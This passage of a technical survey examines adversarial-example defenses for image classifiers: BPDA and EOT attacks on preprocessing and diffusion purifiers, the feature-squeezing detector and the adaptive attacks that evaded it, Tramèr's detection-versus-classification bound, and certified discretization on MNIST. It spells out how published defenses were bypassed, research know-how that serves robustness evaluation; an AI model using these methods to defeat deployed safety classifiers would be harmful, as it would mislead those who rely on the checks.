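Qiu and colleagues wanted to build a defense that BPDA could not break. They reasoned that if the attack relies on g(x) ≈ x, a defender should choose preprocessing that changes the image a lot without changing its label. They combined feature distillation, a form of JPEG compression tuned for neural networks, with one of two random operations. One, from earlier work, rescales and pads the image. The other is their own and distorts it by stretching and squeezing a grid. These are the distances between original and preprocessed images, beside the accuracy that remained under BPDA:

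| Preprocessing | ℓ2 distance from original | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection | 0.015 | below 5% |
| Total variance minimization | 0.034 | below 5% |
| SHIELD (random JPEG levels) | 0.041 | below 5% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.071 | below 5% |
| Feature distillation | 0.134 | about 40% |
| Feature distillation + grid distortion | 0.194 | 57% |
| Feature distillation + rescaling and padding | 0.241 | 63% |

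The first five accuracies were measured after 50 rounds, and the last two when the attack used up its budget, after 231 and 188 rounds. Adding EOT hardly helped the attack. Accuracy with the grid distortion was still 58%, and the attack hit its target on only 7% of images.

Distance alone probably doesn't explain this pattern. The random operations move pixels. If preprocessing shifts an image three pixels to the right, the gradient at each output pixel belongs to the input pixel three places to the left, but the identity stand-in applies it to the wrong pixel. Rounding leaves every pixel in place, and a brighter input never gives a darker output. One-bit rounding changes uniformly distributed values by a root mean square of 0.29, more than anything in the table, yet raising a pixel's value is still the only way to raise its rounded value.

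Qiu and colleagues also broke their own defense with an attack that ignored the compression, used EOT on the random distortion alone, and tested each resulting image against the complete defense. It hit its target on 40% of images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000. Adversarial examples therefore existed, and BPDA had failed to find them because it used the wrong approximation. Qiu and colleagues consider the new attack impractical because the 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours, and they could slow it further by compressing the image two or three times. Athalye and colleagues had argued against this kind of defense two years earlier, on the grounds that a classifier isn't more robust just because attacking it takes longer.

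### When a closer stand-in gives a worse gradient

An obvious remedy is to train a neural network to imitate the preprocessing and use that network as the stand-in. The designers of BaRT, a defense that applies a random series of image transformations, tested it in this way. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared several ways of getting a gradient. Each attack was PGD with EOT, with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255:

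| Gradient used by the attack | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all of them | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, learned stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacks that used the learned stand-ins did worse than attacks that treated the transformations as if they left the image unchanged. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. The stand-ins were small networks in which each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they could not imitate a crop that moves pixels much farther across a 224-pixel image. Their training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The networks were trained on original images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already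 changed. And because the attack backpropagates through several transformations in a row, one bad stand-in can spoil the whole gradient.

The imitating networks could also mislead an attack, because they were trained to match each transformation's output, while the attack uses their slopes. Two functions can be close in value but have very different slopes. For example, x + 0.001 sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope swings between −4 and 6. An attacker who used it as a stand-in for x would often push pixels the wrong way. The ramps for thermometer encoding have inaccurate values, but their slopes are good enough to break the defense. At a pixel value of 0.66, the sixth ramp is at 0.06 where the real bit is 1. Athalye and colleagues ask only that the stand-in be similar to the real operation, and these cases suggest that it has to be similar in how its output responds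 to a change in input.

Taking more steps doesn't necessarily make up for a poor approximate gradient, because random errors tend to cancel over many steps but a biased gradient makes similar errors each time. *MuProp* (2015), which proposed an unbiased gradient estimator for training networks with random units, describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance, and reports that its own method did significantly better on some tasks.

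Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that defenses based on random transformations use only differentiable ones, so that attackers and defenders can compute exact gradients. That would rule out rounding. They had a practical motive as well, since a defender needs a good attack for adversarial training. When they tried to combine random transformations with adversarial training, their introduction says, the attack was too weak to produce useful training examples, which is the same trouble that thermometer encoding had. (Their abstract is more positive and speaks of a large gain in robustness.)

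### Diffusion purifiers

BPDA has led to the largest overestimates of robustness for diffusion-based purification, a newer kind of preprocessing. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The defense adds enough noise to the incoming image to drown out an adversarial perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. Backpropagating through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so many designers of these defenses used BPDA instead and regarded it as the strongest adaptive attack available.

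Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, backpropagated through the defense itself. Where memory didn't allow this, they used a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Defense | BPDA | Gradient through the defense or a shorter version |
|---|---|---|
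| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DISCO's designers had also relied on BPDA, though DISCO is not a diffusion model. Under BPDA, DiffPure appeared more robust than the best model on RobustBench today. *ADBM* (2024) computed full gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and got a robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

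The shorter purifier is also an approximation, so an approximate gradient can work on these defenses too, but the identity approximates them poorly. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared what different purifiers do to a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG changed it little, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. They give this difference as the reason BPDA works on blurring filters and JPEG but not on diffusion purifiers.

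Their attack results mostly support the idea that BPDA works less well on defenses far from the identity. All the attacks in this comparison used a three-step diffusion purifier as a substitute and had no access to the actual defense. At a budget of 4/255, BPDA with EOT fooled the classifier on 78% of images behind a simple averaging filter, 54% behind JPEG and 16% behind DiffPure. PGD with exact gradients through the substitute raised the DiffPure figure to 64%. But BPDA also succeeded on 64% of images behind another diffusion purifier, SSNI, which is more than behind JPEG, so distance from the identity doesn't fully explain how well BPDA works.

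Some purification papers still rely on BPDA for comparisons. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT of 83.20% for its own method, 81.40% for DiffPure and 76.22% for GDMP. Lee and Kim had reduced GDMP's accuracy to 24% a year earlier. *PurSAMERE* (2026) compares its method with other purifiers under 20 steps of BPDA and claims an average of 66.23% across three distance measures. Given how far earlier figures fell, robust accuracy measured with BPDA should count as a loose upper bound until someone has attacked using gradients through the purifier itself.

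## Feature squeezing: detecting attacks by comparing predictions

A defense that can't classify an adversarial image correctly may still be able to detect it and refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues give the examples of a drone that returns to its base when it detects an attack, and an online service that blocks whoever sent the image. Their detector rounds or smooths the image and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. The prediction for an ordinary photograph barely changes, but an adversarial image often gets its true label back, so a large change is a sign of an attack.

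### How the detector works

Let g(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. The detector then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image as it arrived.
2. Squeeze the image in two or three different ways, and run the same classifier on each copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original. This is the ℓ1 distance.
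4. Take the largest distance as the image's score. If it exceeds a threshold, reject the image. Otherwise, return the label of the original.

With sₖ as the k-th squeezer, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \max_k \left\| g(x) - g(s_k(x)) \right\|_1$$

It is 0 if squeezing changes nothing, and 2 if all the probability moves to classes that had none before. Here is an invented example with three classes, for an ordinary picture of a cat and an adversarial one:

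| Image | Version | Cat | Dog | Truck | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Ordinary | Rounded | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary | Smoothed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | Original | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | – |
| Adversarial | Rounded | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial | Smoothed | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.66 |

The ordinary image scores 0.20 and the adversarial one scores 1.66. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 is 1.14, so the detector would accept the ordinary image and reject the adversarial one. With rounding as the only squeezer, it would have accepted both.

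Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, choosing a value that at most 5% of them exceed, so it isn't tuned to any particular attack. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. It was much lower on MNIST because squeezing changes predictions on black-and-white digits far less than on color photographs. A squeezer that is too coarse is useless for detection. For example, rounding CIFAR-10 images to 1 bit changes the predictions on clean images so much that the threshold has to be 1.9997, and the detector then catches only 1.3% of the adversarial examples.

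With a threshold as high as 1.14, the detector can miss low-confidence adversarial examples. The ℓ1 distance is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so the detector flags an image only if more than 57% of the probability moves. Suppose an attacker alters a cat image so that the classifier gives 50% to dog, 45% to cat and 5% to truck. Even if squeezing restores cat to 100%, the score is only 1.10, and the detector accepts the image as a dog. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to give high confidence because, they write, low-confidence examples would be easily rejected. But the detector they describe has no separate check on confidence.

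### Why rounding needs smoothing

Rounding can undo small changes to many pixels, but it can't undo a change from black to white. Median smoothing can undo that change when it affects an isolated pixel, because it replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a 2 by 2 window contains the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0 and the white pixel disappears. Smoothing doesn't remove a small shift applied to every pixel in the window, because the median shifts too.

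On MNIST, the two squeezers complemented each other. A detector with only 1-bit rounding caught at least 98% of the successful examples from each ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attack, but about 56% of those from the ℓ0 Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels. A detector with only a 3 by 3 median filter caught 89% to 100% of these ℓ0 examples, but only 11% of the BIM examples. A detector that combines the squeezers uses the largest distance as its score, so either one can cause it to flag an input.

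For color images, Xu and colleagues added a third squeezer, non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wide area of the image. On CIFAR-10, all three squeezers together caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples, barely more than the 83.6% caught by a 2 by 2 median filter alone. The 5-bit rounding in that combination caught only 30.9% on its own, so the detector's success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for discretization.

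### Detection rates against static attacks

Xu and colleagues reused the adversarial images from their tests of single squeezers. They set the threshold on half of the data and measured detection on the other half. The best combinations caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. They also rejected 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of the clean images. The detection rates varied greatly from attack to attack (where there are two numbers, they are for two different target classes):

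| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| BIM | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | – | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | 100% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 100% | 100% | 91%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 91%, 94% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100% | 84%, 88% | – |

On CIFAR-10, six of the eleven attacks are versions of Carlini-Wagner, which the detector almost always catches, so they raise its average detection rate. An attacker would do better with FGSM, which fooled the undefended network on 85% of images. The detector missed 79% of those, so roughly two thirds of all images would get a wrong label without an alarm. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image, used about half the usual perturbation budget and required no knowledge of the detector.

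The low detection rate for FGSM doesn't seem to be due to chance. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested feature squeezing on their own networks, again with attackers unaware of the defense. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 29%, 35% and 33% of FGSM examples at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels, with 5% false alarms. On MNIST, it caught 94.6% on average, but the rate fell as the attacks grew stronger. For BIM, it fell from 99% at a budget of 32 levels to 90% at 80.

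False alarms are also a problem where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a 5% false alarm rate means about 50 false alarms for every attack caught. Xu and colleagues tried stricter thresholds when they compared their detector with MagNet, which trains an autoencoder to filter images. On CIFAR-10, at a false alarm rate of 1.28%, feature squeezing caught 62% of successful adversarial examples and MagNet caught 50%. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.40%, feature squeezing caught 79% and MagNet caught 96%.

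### More confident adversarial examples

An attacker can evade the detector without adapting to it by making the wrong prediction harder to disturb, for instance by raising κ, the logit margin that the Carlini-Wagner attack requires. On MNIST, the detection threshold of 0.0029 allows only about 0.15% of the probability to move between classes. If the network is almost certain of the wrong class before squeezing, it must still assign that class at least 99.85% afterwards, which takes a lead of about 6.5 logits over a single rival. An example with κ = 10 can therefore lose only 3.5 logits of its lead and still evade detection, while one with κ = 40 can lose more than 33.

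Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested this on 100 images per dataset, with Xu and colleagues' own networks and thresholds. They started from κ = 10, the value in the original evaluation, and raised it. They also used EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that adds an ℓ1 penalty to the distortion term and so concentrates the change in fewer pixels. These are the untargeted results, with success meaning a wrong label and no alarm:

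| Images | κ | Carlini-Wagner success | Mean ℓ2 | EAD success | Mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

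No targeted Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 10 evaded the CIFAR-10 detector, consistent with the near-perfect detection rates that Xu and colleagues reported. But they measured those rates only on targeted versions of the attack. The untargeted version, with the same κ, succeeded on about a third of the images.

The examples still had to change the images more. Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but on CIFAR-10 the largest change to any value averaged 0.13 for Carlini-Wagner at κ = 50, about four times the usual budget. BIM evaded the detector on every CIFAR-10 image with an average ℓ∞ change of 0.070, a little over twice the usual budget. On MNIST it needed 0.9, and Sharma and Chen concede that the result is clearly distorted. Their results show that the published detection rates depended on weak attack settings, but not what the detector's robust accuracy is at a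 standard budget.

### The adaptive attack

Xu, Evans and Qi wrote in an early note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), that adapting to the detector "appears to be non-trivial". An adaptive attacker has to make the classifier mislabel the unsqueezed image while keeping its predictions on all the squeezed copies close to that wrong prediction. He et al. managed this within months, using a Carlini-Wagner attack that minimizes ℓ2 distortion. To find out whether several weak defenses could add up to a strong one, they attacked each squeezer before attacking the combination.

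Median smoothing was easy to attack because it has a usable gradient. The median of a window is normally the value of one of its pixels, so backpropagation can pass the gradient to that pixel. He et al. made the filter part of the network and found adversarial examples for every image, with about the same distortion as without the filter. On MNIST, a 5 by 5 filter reduced the average distortion of the adversarial examples from 1.38 to 0.61.

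Rounding has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran the optimizer on the network without it. After every step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the network still misclassified it. They repeated the search from many random starting points and kept the successful image nearest to the original. This method is cruder than BPDA, which computes the gradient at the rounded image. They admit that they relied on the optimizer "stumbling across" images that stayed adversarial after rounding. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image at 1 bit, with an average distortion of 3.86. At 3 bits or more, the distortion was between 1.33 and 1.44, about the same as without rounding.

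The attack on the full detector combines the two methods:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change.
2. Run the network on the current image and on its smoothed copy, and compute the gradient of the loss for both. Leave the rounded copy out of the gradient.
3. Move the image in the direction that makes both predictions wrong while keeping the distortion small. The two gradients count equally.
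4. Run the complete detector, including the rounded copy. If the label is wrong and the score is below the threshold, save the image.
5. Keep the saved image nearest to the original.

Xu and colleagues, who later ran the attack code, describe an extra penalty on the ℓ1 distance between the predictions. The detector was an early version with a threshold of 0.3076. Its score was the largest distance between any two of the three predictions, so it also compared the predictions on the squeezed copies with each other.

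The attack succeeded on every image. These are the average ℓ2 distortions:

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2 by 2 median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector with both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so they were less suspicious on average by the detector's own measure.

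### What the distortions mean

On CIFAR-10, beating the whole detector took less distortion than beating rounding alone. This must be due to a weakness in the attack on rounding, because nearly every image that beats the detector also beats rounding. An image that gets past the detector has nearly the same prediction before and after rounding. With a score of 0.168, the rounded copy must have the same wrong label as the original whenever that label leads by more than 17 percentage points. Adversarial examples against rounding therefore existed at an average distance of about 0.6, but the attack on rounding alone found only more distant ones, averaging 0.945. Requiring the smoothed copy to be wrong as well may have led the search to changes that survive disturbance in general.

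The distortions in the table are therefore upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and better attacks might lower them. The 4.76 on MNIST is especially uncertain because the attack had no gradient for 1-bit rounding, the stronger of the two squeezers used there.

He and colleagues found that attacks needed 3.4 times as much distortion to beat the detector as to fool an undefended network on MNIST, and 2.8 times as much on CIFAR-10. They sampled 100 images per dataset, dropped those that the network already misclassified, and set no limit on the distortion. Because there was no limit, their 100% success rate doesn't mean that the detector has near-zero robustness at a given distortion budget.

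On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 distortion of 0.601 is equivalent to changing every value by less than 3 of the 256 levels, which is hard to see. On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 pixels from black to white, compared with 2 pixels for the undefended network. He and colleagues call both distortions small, but Xu and colleagues disagree about MNIST.

### Searching among rounded images

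He and colleagues also tried an attack that searches directly among rounded images. It uses the Gumbel-Softmax method, which turns a choice among discrete options into a smooth problem. The attack assigns each color value of each pixel a probability distribution over the permitted levels. At every step, it draws an image from these distributions, runs the network on it, and uses the gradient to make harmful levels more likely. It resembles LS-PGA, the attack on thermometer codes, but draws new random noise at every step.

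The method found an adversarial example for every image, but with more distortion than the simpler method. The average distortion was 7.49 compared with 3.86 on MNIST at 1 bit, and 2.32 compared with 0.945 on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits.

Some of this distance comes from how He and colleagues measured it. The attack produces an image that is already rounded, and rounding alone moves the original CIFAR-10 images by 2.27 on average. But an attacker doesn't have to submit the rounded image. A pixel that stays in its original bucket can keep its original value, and a black MNIST pixel that should become white only has to rise past 0.5. These corrections would shrink the distortion without changing the prediction.

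Rounding doesn't explain the whole difference. At 7 bits on MNIST, rounding moves an image by only 0.029, but the attack's average distortion was 5.63. He et al. write that the distances are not much larger than those from rounding alone, which is true of their CIFAR-10 result but not of their MNIST result. The attack's search must have been poor at finding nearby adversarial examples.

### Two other combinations of defenses

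He and colleagues attacked two more ensembles to see whether the result was peculiar to feature squeezing. One, called specialists+1, combines a classifier for all ten digits with specialists trained on subsets of classes that attacks often confuse. Disagreement among them lowers the system's confidence and marks an image as suspicious. He and colleagues minimized the sum of the losses of all the classifiers that could recognize the target class. On every MNIST image they tried, they got all these classifiers to agree on the wrong digit. The average distortion was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

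The other ensemble combined three independent CIFAR-10 detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network that learns to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector does the same using the classifier's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues' detector estimates how typical an image's final hidden-layer values are. Evading all three detectors at once raised the average distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already examined ten such methods and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

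He and colleagues suggest that ensembles add so little because adversarial examples transfer between detectors. They made examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two:

| Examples made against | Fooled Gong | Fooled Metzen | Fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to either of the others. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half of the adversarial examples that fooled the other, but an adaptive attacker can optimize against all three detectors at once.

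### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues responded in the final version of their paper by running the adaptive attack against their newer MNIST detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundred times stricter than the one He and colleagues faced. Untargeted attacks succeeded 68% of the time, down from 100%. Targeted attacks succeeded 44% of the time when the target was the next digit and 24% when it was the class the network considered least likely. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, 60 times as long as the ordinary ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack.

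The lower success rates may reflect a weak attack more than a strong detector. Sharma and Chen used the same network and threshold, and their EAD attack, which ignored the detector, succeeded more often than the attack designed to evade it. With κ = 40, EAD examples succeeded on 97% of images when untargeted and on 100% when the target was the least likely class.

Xu and colleagues' stronger argument in the reply is that many of the adaptive attack's digits look obviously suspicious or unrecognizable. The attack could change any pixel by any amount, and in the successful untargeted examples, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, the success rate dropped to 1% for untargeted attacks and 0% for both kinds of targeted attack.

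But the clipping test probably understates what an attacker could do with a budget of 0.3. The attack minimizes ℓ2 distortion, which favors large changes to some pixels. If Xu and colleagues clipped these changes only after the search, as their description suggests, they cut off changes that the attack relied on. An attack that stayed within the budget throughout would have spread its changes over more pixels. The detector may still be considerably robust at 0.3 on MNIST, because most pixels are too far from the rounding cutoff for a change of that size to push them across it. That robustness would come from the dataset, though, and Xu and colleagues tested the adaptive attack only on MNIST because they had no TensorFlow version of the non-local means filter that their color detectors use.

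They also proposed making the squeezers random, so that an attacker can't know exactly which operation to prepare for. In their experiment, the cutoff for 1-bit rounding followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They then gave the attacker a countermeasure, which was to prepare for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. These are the success rates without any limit on distortion:

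| Detector and attack | Untargeted | Next digit | Least likely digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff, adaptive attack | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff, same attack | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

An attack that prepared for just three cutoffs recovered much of the lost success, and when it targeted the least likely class, it did better than it had against the fixed detector. The examples became more distorted, with average ℓ2 distortion rising from 2.80 to 3.63 for untargeted attacks, and Xu and colleagues again found many of them unrecognizable. But neither attack had a gradient through the rounding. BPDA combined with EOT would supply one, so these rates probably overstate the detector's robustness.

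Xu and colleagues conclude that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation" but makes the attacker's task substantially different. Their evidence supports this for MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 they present no evidence against He and colleagues' result, in which the distortion was small.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Researchers turned to detection partly because it looked easier than classifying adversarial images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. He calls a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of x. He converts any such detector into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects an image.

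Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the new classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whatever image x′ the search finds can't be far from x, by the triangle inequality:

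$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector accepts an image within ε of x only if it labels the image correctly, so the classifier's answer is correct. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image for which the classifier labels some other image within ε/2 differently. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the midpoint between x and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly.

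Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within a given distance is intractable for a deep network. A robust detector therefore implies only a very slow robust classifier. Tramèr argues that even a slow one would be surprising, since nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by giving it more computing time when it classifies an image. The limit seems to be data, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones.

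Tramèr uses the result as a plausibility check, comparing a detector's claimed accuracy at ε with the accuracy of the best classifiers at ε/2. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined, the claim implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and he treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. On CIFAR-10, the best such detector had 37% guaranteed accuracy at 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier had 39% at 4/255.

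Feature squeezing is among the 12, but the case against it is less clear than it appears in the table. For ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, Tramèr derives a claimed accuracy of at least 67%, compared with 54% for a robust classifier at 0.5. His general formula subtracts misses and false alarms from clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 68%, so 8% false alarms leave at most 60%, even if the detector misses nothing. Subtracting the overall miss rate of 14% as well gives 46%, which is below the classifier's 54%. The same calculation gives 66% if it starts from the network's top-5 accuracy of 88%, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most likely. The 67% may come from top-5 accuracy, but comparing it with the classifier's 54% would then be unfair if the 54% counts only the top answer.

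The MNIST figure in the defenders' reply also passes the check. With 99.4% clean accuracy, a 4.0% false alarm rate and a 1% attack success rate at ε = 0.3, the detector's accuracy would be about 94%. This implies a classifier with 94% accuracy at ε = 0.15, which is plausible because adversarially trained networks already reach about 93% at ε = 0.3.

A claim can pass the check and still be false. Xu and colleagues' overall CIFAR-10 rates work out to about 74% accuracy, and the FGSM examples had an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.016, or 4/255. Tramèr reports 85% accuracy for the best robust classifier at half that distance, so 74% would not have looked suspicious. Yet FGSM, without any adaptation, caused wrong labels that the detector missed on about two thirds of the images.

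## How much protection discretization can give

Attacks using BPDA showed that the published discretization defenses were much weaker than reported, but didn't rule out discretization altogether. If every pixel value is farther from the nearest bucket boundary than the attack budget, rounding removes any perturbation within that budget, however good the attacker's gradient is.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack

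Suppose that every pixel value of an image x is more than ε away from every bucket boundary:

$$|x_i - b| > \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } x_i \text{ and every boundary } b$$

Then no perturbation of at most ε per pixel can change the discretized image. The proof takes two lines:

1. The attacker can only move xᵢ between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and this range contains no boundary, so all of it lies in one bucket.
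2. Every pixel therefore keeps its level, so the classifier receives the same input as before and returns the same label.

The argument covers thermometer codes as well as rounding, because both start by sorting pixel values into buckets. It applies most easily when the data are already discrete, since every value is then half a step from the nearest boundary. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) reports that rounding binary inputs kept accuracy under FGSM equal to clean accuracy for ε up to 0.3. It attributes this to the rounding step and does not claim that the learned model is robust.

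A single pixel near a boundary breaks the condition. Even with 1-bit rounding and ε = 0.031, about 190 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image lie within reach of the cutoff if the values are uniformly distributed. Most MNIST digits also fail the condition at ε = 0.3, but each has only a few dozen pixels within reach of the cutoff. A digit is still safe if the classifier gives the right label for every combination of values that those pixels can take after rounding.

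### Checking every combination on MNIST

Chen and colleagues used this idea to certify individual images. For each pixel, they listed the levels that an attacker could reach. They then ran the classifier on every possible combination, and certified the image if the label was always correct. An image with 20 exposed pixels has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and every further pixel doubles the number. They gave up on images with more than 2²⁵ to 2³⁰ combinations, depending on the budget, and counted them as failures. These are the results for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

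| ε | Certified correct | Too many combinations | Wrong for some combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 0.43% | 2.14% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 1.30% | 2.27% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 29.18% | 1.81% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 74.38% | 0.66% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 95.67% | 0.02% |

The classifier labels 98.1% of the images correctly without an attack, and at ε = 0.1 the certificate covers almost all of those. The 96.43% is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no future attack at that budget can reduce accuracy on these images below it. The best certified figure Chen and colleagues knew of was 94.18%, from a much more complicated method.

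The collapse at larger budgets is mostly due to the amount of computation the check requires, since the share of images with a known wrong combination stays small. At ε = 0.3, the best measured accuracy under attack was 97.3%, so the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 4% and 97%.

### Levels chosen to fit the data

Evenly spaced levels take no account of where a dataset's pixel values lie. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images, with one class near 0.6 and the other near 1. One-bit rounding turns both into 1, although a boundary at 0.8 would separate them. They therefore took the levels, which they call codewords, from the training images:

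1. Count how often each pixel value occurs. In a color image, a value is a whole color, not a single channel.
2. Add the most frequent value to the codebook.
3. Delete all pixels within a distance r of it, so that the next codeword can't be too close.
4. Go back to step 1 until the codebook has k codewords.

At test time, the defense replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword. A good codebook needs codewords that are far apart, so that an attacker can't push a pixel from one to another. It also needs codewords that represent the images well enough for a classifier to recognize them.

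Chen and colleagues proved that their method achieves both on an idealized kind of image. Every pixel starts as one of k true colors, which are at least Γ apart, and then shifts by noise of at most Γ/8. Given enough training pixels, the algorithm finds each true color with an error of at most ν, where ν is less than Γ/16. The theorem allows the attacker a budget of up to 5ν. The distance from an attacked pixel to its own codeword is then at most the sum of the noise, the attack and the codeword's error:

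$$\frac{\Gamma}{8} + 5\nu + \nu < \frac{\Gamma}{8} + \frac{6\,\Gamma}{16} = \frac{\Gamma}{2}$$

By the same reasoning, the pixel is more than Γ/2 from every other codeword, so discretization always maps it back to its own. The attacker therefore cannot affect the discretized image, and the classifier only has to tolerate a slightly inaccurate palette.

MNIST comes close to this ideal. If the true colors are black and white, Γ is 1 and the theorem covers budgets up to 5/16 (about 0.31), just above the usual budget of 0.3. But that requires every pixel to lie within 1/8 of black or white, and about a tenth of MNIST pixels don't.

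CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition. Pixels could occupy only about a quarter of the range in each color channel, because clusters with a radius of Γ/8 must have centers Γ apart. That leaves about 1/64 of all possible colors, or roughly 260,000, while the CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million different colors. When Chen and colleagues plotted these colors, they found no separate clusters. The most crowded region was the line of greys, and their algorithm placed its codewords there. These codewords represent vivid colors poorly, and the pixels around them don't form well-separated groups.

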